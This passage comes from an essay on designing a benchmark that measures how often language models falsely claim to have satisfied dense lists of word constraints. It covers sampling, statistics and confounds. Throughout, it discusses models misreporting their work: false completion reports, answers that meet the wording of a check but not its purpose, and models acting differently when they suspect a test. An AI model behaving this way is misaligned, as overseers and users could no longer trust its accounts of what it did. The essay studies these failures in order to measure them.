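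The program should check each instruction directly instead of comparing the story with the solver's solution, because other solutions may be equally good. Vasileva's audit found that 106 of 189 logic-grid puzzles had several right answers, although the grading program accepted only one. The audit also found answers that followed the wording of an instruction but not its purpose. When the instruction was to include code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones. A model could similarly write a story and add a bare list of nouns at the end, so the tester has to decide in advance whether that counts.

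A yes-or-no report lets a program do the rest of the scoring. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* warns against using a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, because such judges infer success from the confident wording that makes a false claim convincing.

The main graph would plot three rates against density: the model's success rate on satisfiable lists, its false-report rate when it fails on them, and its false-completion rate on unsatisfiable lists. A second graph of the false-report rate against the model's own failure rate would make it easier to compare models of different ability.

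### Why the solution can't come first

A tester could avoid using a solver by first choosing a combination of words, then keeping only instructions that the combination satisfies. Every list of instructions would then have a solution, but lists with many solutions would appear too often. A list with 50 solutions could have started from any of them, so it is 50 times as likely to appear as a list with one.

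The size of the bias can be calculated. Suppose another combination differs from the chosen one in d of the 20 words. It breaks a given instruction with probability 1/7 if the instruction involves any of those d words, and can't break it otherwise. If f_d is the probability that an instruction involves none of them, the expected number of solutions for a list with 85 instructions is

the sum, for d from 0 to 20, of C(20, d) × ((6 + f_d) / 7)^85,

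where C(20, d) is the number of ways to choose d words from 20. The sum is about 54. Ordinary random lists of this size that have any solutions average about 18. Lists built around a solution are therefore looser than their density suggests.

Building each list around a solution also removes the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable lists that the test is supposed to use. At a density of 6, nearly all random lists are unsatisfiable, but every list built around a solution is satisfiable.

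Drawing lists at random and discarding the unsatisfiable ones gives every satisfiable list the same chance of appearing. But discarding lists can still distort a test that mixes different types of instruction. Vasileva's generator rejected nearly all combinations of 12 instructions, and the types that clash most often were less common in the combinations it kept. Word instructions all have the same form, so discarding lists can't change the mix of types.

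### How many failures to collect

If a model makes false reports about a share p of its failures, the 95% margin of error from n independent failures is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when p is one half. At that value, a margin of 10 percentage points gives n = 96, so each density needs about 96 failed answers to satisfiable lists. A model that fails half the time must attempt 192 lists to produce that many, and one that fails a tenth of the time must attempt 960. Unsatisfiable lists require fewer attempts because every story fails.

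With 96 failures at each of two densities, a real change in the false-report rate from 40% to 60% would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Detecting a change from 45% to 55% just as reliably would take about 390 failures at each density. The simple formula is also unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of the 96 reports is false, it gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, which Verma used for accuracy estimates, runs from 0% to about 4%.

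The failures have to come from different lists. Suppose they come from 24 lists, each in four versions, and reports on versions of the same list have a correlation of 0.5. The failures would then be equivalent to only about 38 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 16 points. Kutomanov cites an analysis of existing benchmarks in which accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

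### Separating density from prompt length

Going from 40 to 120 instructions triples the length of the list, so an increase in false reports could be due to length rather than density. The tester can separate the two effects by also changing the number of nouns.

| Nouns | Instructions | Density | Expected solutions | Chance that a random combination works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 5,000 | 1 in 209 |
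| 30 | 60 | 2 | 356,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 350 | 1 in 3,000 |

The two lists with a density of 2 differ in length. The two lists with 60 instructions have different densities, but a random combination is equally likely to work for either, because the chance is (7/8)^m, where m is the number of instructions. Keeping this chance equal matters because Hazra and colleagues found that most models' accuracy was closely related to the share of combinations that work. If a model's false-report rate differs between the two 60-instruction lists, neither length nor the chance of a lucky guess can explain the difference.

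The comparison still isn't perfect, since the 30-noun list gives the model more words to track. It also works less well near the threshold, where the lists that have a solution are no longer typical of lists of that size.

### Output limits, tools and wording

Longer lists of instructions need longer answers, especially when the model has to give a verdict on each of 120. The output limit should be the same at every density and generous enough for the longest report. Answers that reach the limit need their own category, as timeouts do. The tester can't rely on the model's provider to identify them. In one of Verma's experiments, the provider marked none of 171 answers as cut off, but 45 had used at least 95% of the limit.

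The main test has to disable code and solvers, and the tester should check the logs to confirm that the model used neither. Another version could allow code only after the model finishes its story, when a few lines of code would be enough to find every broken instruction. A false report would then mean that the model didn't run the check, ran it wrongly or ignored the result, and the tester could tell which from the log.

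The order of the instructions may also matter. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two instructions conflict, models are more likely to follow the later one. In a study of required words that Kutomanov describes, GPT-4 favoured words near the start of the list, while Llama 3 8B favoured those near the end. This is another reason to shuffle each list several times and average the results. The program should also reassign the nouns at random for each list, so that words that naturally go together, such as "river" and "boat", don't affect every list in the same way.

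Differently worded sentences can state the same constraint. "Mention river, or omit stone, or mention lamp" means the same as "if you mention stone, also mention river or lamp", which is closer to how people write rules. If models report more truthfully about one version than the other at the same density, the difference comes from the wording. Each density should therefore have the same mix of wordings.

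### Models that recognise the test

A model can't have memorised the answers to newly generated lists, but it may still recognise the type of problem. Liu and colleagues developed their measure of difficulty to train models on satisfiability problems, starting with easy ones. A model trained this way may have had a lot of practice checking clauses, so its reports on a constraint test could be more accurate than its reports on other work.

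A model may also realise that someone is testing its honesty, because few people ask for a story with 85 rules about nouns, and it might then check its work more carefully than usual. The tester can present the same formula as something more ordinary, such as a company's rules for which terms must appear together in its product descriptions, and compare the reports. A difference can't come from the logic, although it could come from the change of subject. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would also help, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

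### The report request and refusals

The circumstances in which a model reports on its work can affect the report more than the state of the work does. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how agents report progress on unfinished tasks. When the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine model deployments, though the task was no closer to completion. These false reports aren't necessarily dishonest, since the agents may have considered their own part done.

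The tester should keep the report request the same at every density and make clear that it concerns the story as written, not the model's effort. Repeating a sample of the reports with a differently worded request would show how much the wording matters. If the new wording changes the false-report rate by about the same amount at every density, the trend doesn't depend on the wording. If it changes the rate only on dense lists, the tester has to publish the curves for both wordings.

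Refusals are likely to become more common as lists get longer, and how the tester counts them can change the false-report rate. Suppose a model responds to 120 satisfiable lists without solving any. It falsely claims success on 60, admits failure on 36 and refuses 24 without attempting a story. Its false-report rate is 62.5% if refusals are excluded and 50% if they count as admissions. Publishing both figures shows how much this choice affects the rate. The tester can also respond to each refusal by asking for a best attempt and the usual report, but should keep these results separate because the model has already expressed doubt.

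### When a stronger model solves every list

A model that never fails has no failures to report, so the test has to get harder as models improve. Arize reran the test from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* and found that it needed a longer list of required words within about a year. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates new satisfiability problems for each evaluation, with 4 to 12 variables and densities from 2.5 to 4.5. Its largest formulas have 54 clauses, fewer than the 60 instructions in the list used here.

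The best way to make the lists harder is to add nouns while keeping the densities the same. With 80 nouns, densities of 2, 3, 4.25 and 6 correspond to 160, 240, 340 and 480 instructions. In a pilot run, the tester can double the number of nouns until the model fails on about half of the satisfiable lists at a middle density, then generate new lists with that many nouns for the main test. Raising the density alone would also cause failures, but mainly because more of the lists would have no solution.

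Some other settings have to change with the number of nouns. A story of 150 to 200 words has little room for 80 required nouns, so the length limit would become a constraint that the solver doesn't account for. Making the story four times as long avoids this. The halfway point moves to a lower density as the number of nouns grows, so the tester also has to measure it again for each size. *BeyondBench* varies the length of clauses and the balance between positive and negative alternatives, and changing either would move the switch as well.

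The old and new models should both attempt some lists of an intermediate size. Otherwise, a difference in their false-report rates could come from the change in list size. If no list size makes both models fail often enough, the tester can still compare them at equal failure rates, but can't tell how they would report on the same problems.

### Comparison with adding unrelated instructions

Adding unrelated instructions, as Vasileva did, is easier and closer to ordinary use. Vasileva estimates that real systems usually combine two to six broad requirements, such as format, length and tone. *AGENTIF* (2025), which collects instructions from AI agent applications, found an average of about 11.9 constraints in 1,723 words. Neither set of requirements resembles a list of 85 rules about nouns. Varied instructions can also reveal that a model reports honestly about some types of instruction, such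 as required words, but not others, such as exact sentence counts.

The disadvantage is that the tester doesn't know how the instructions affect one another. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) increased the number of instructions to ten and found that growing tension and conflict between them was an important reason performance declined. They developed a score that measures this conflict, which could help a tester choose instructions that interfere less.

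Kutomanov reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only style rule. With five other style rules, the figures fell to 2% and 20%. The results don't show how much of the fall came from having more rules to remember and how much from the rules making one another harder to follow.

Kutomanov's own test removes these interactions. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another, so following one rule never makes another harder. In 642,430 individual replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. The test measures how many instructions a model can carry out at once, but it involves no search and can never become impossible. A density test keeps the interactions and varies them by a known amount. It also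 lets the tester prove whether an answer exists, which is rarely possible with a varied set of writing instructions.

The drawback is that its results may apply only to rules about words. A tester can check this by giving the same model word lists and essays, adjusted so that it fails both equally often, and asking for the same kind of report on each. If the model falsely reported success on 60% of its failed word lists but only 20% of its failed essays, the word lists would be a poor predictor of its honesty in ordinary writing, even if the tester had controlled their density precisely.
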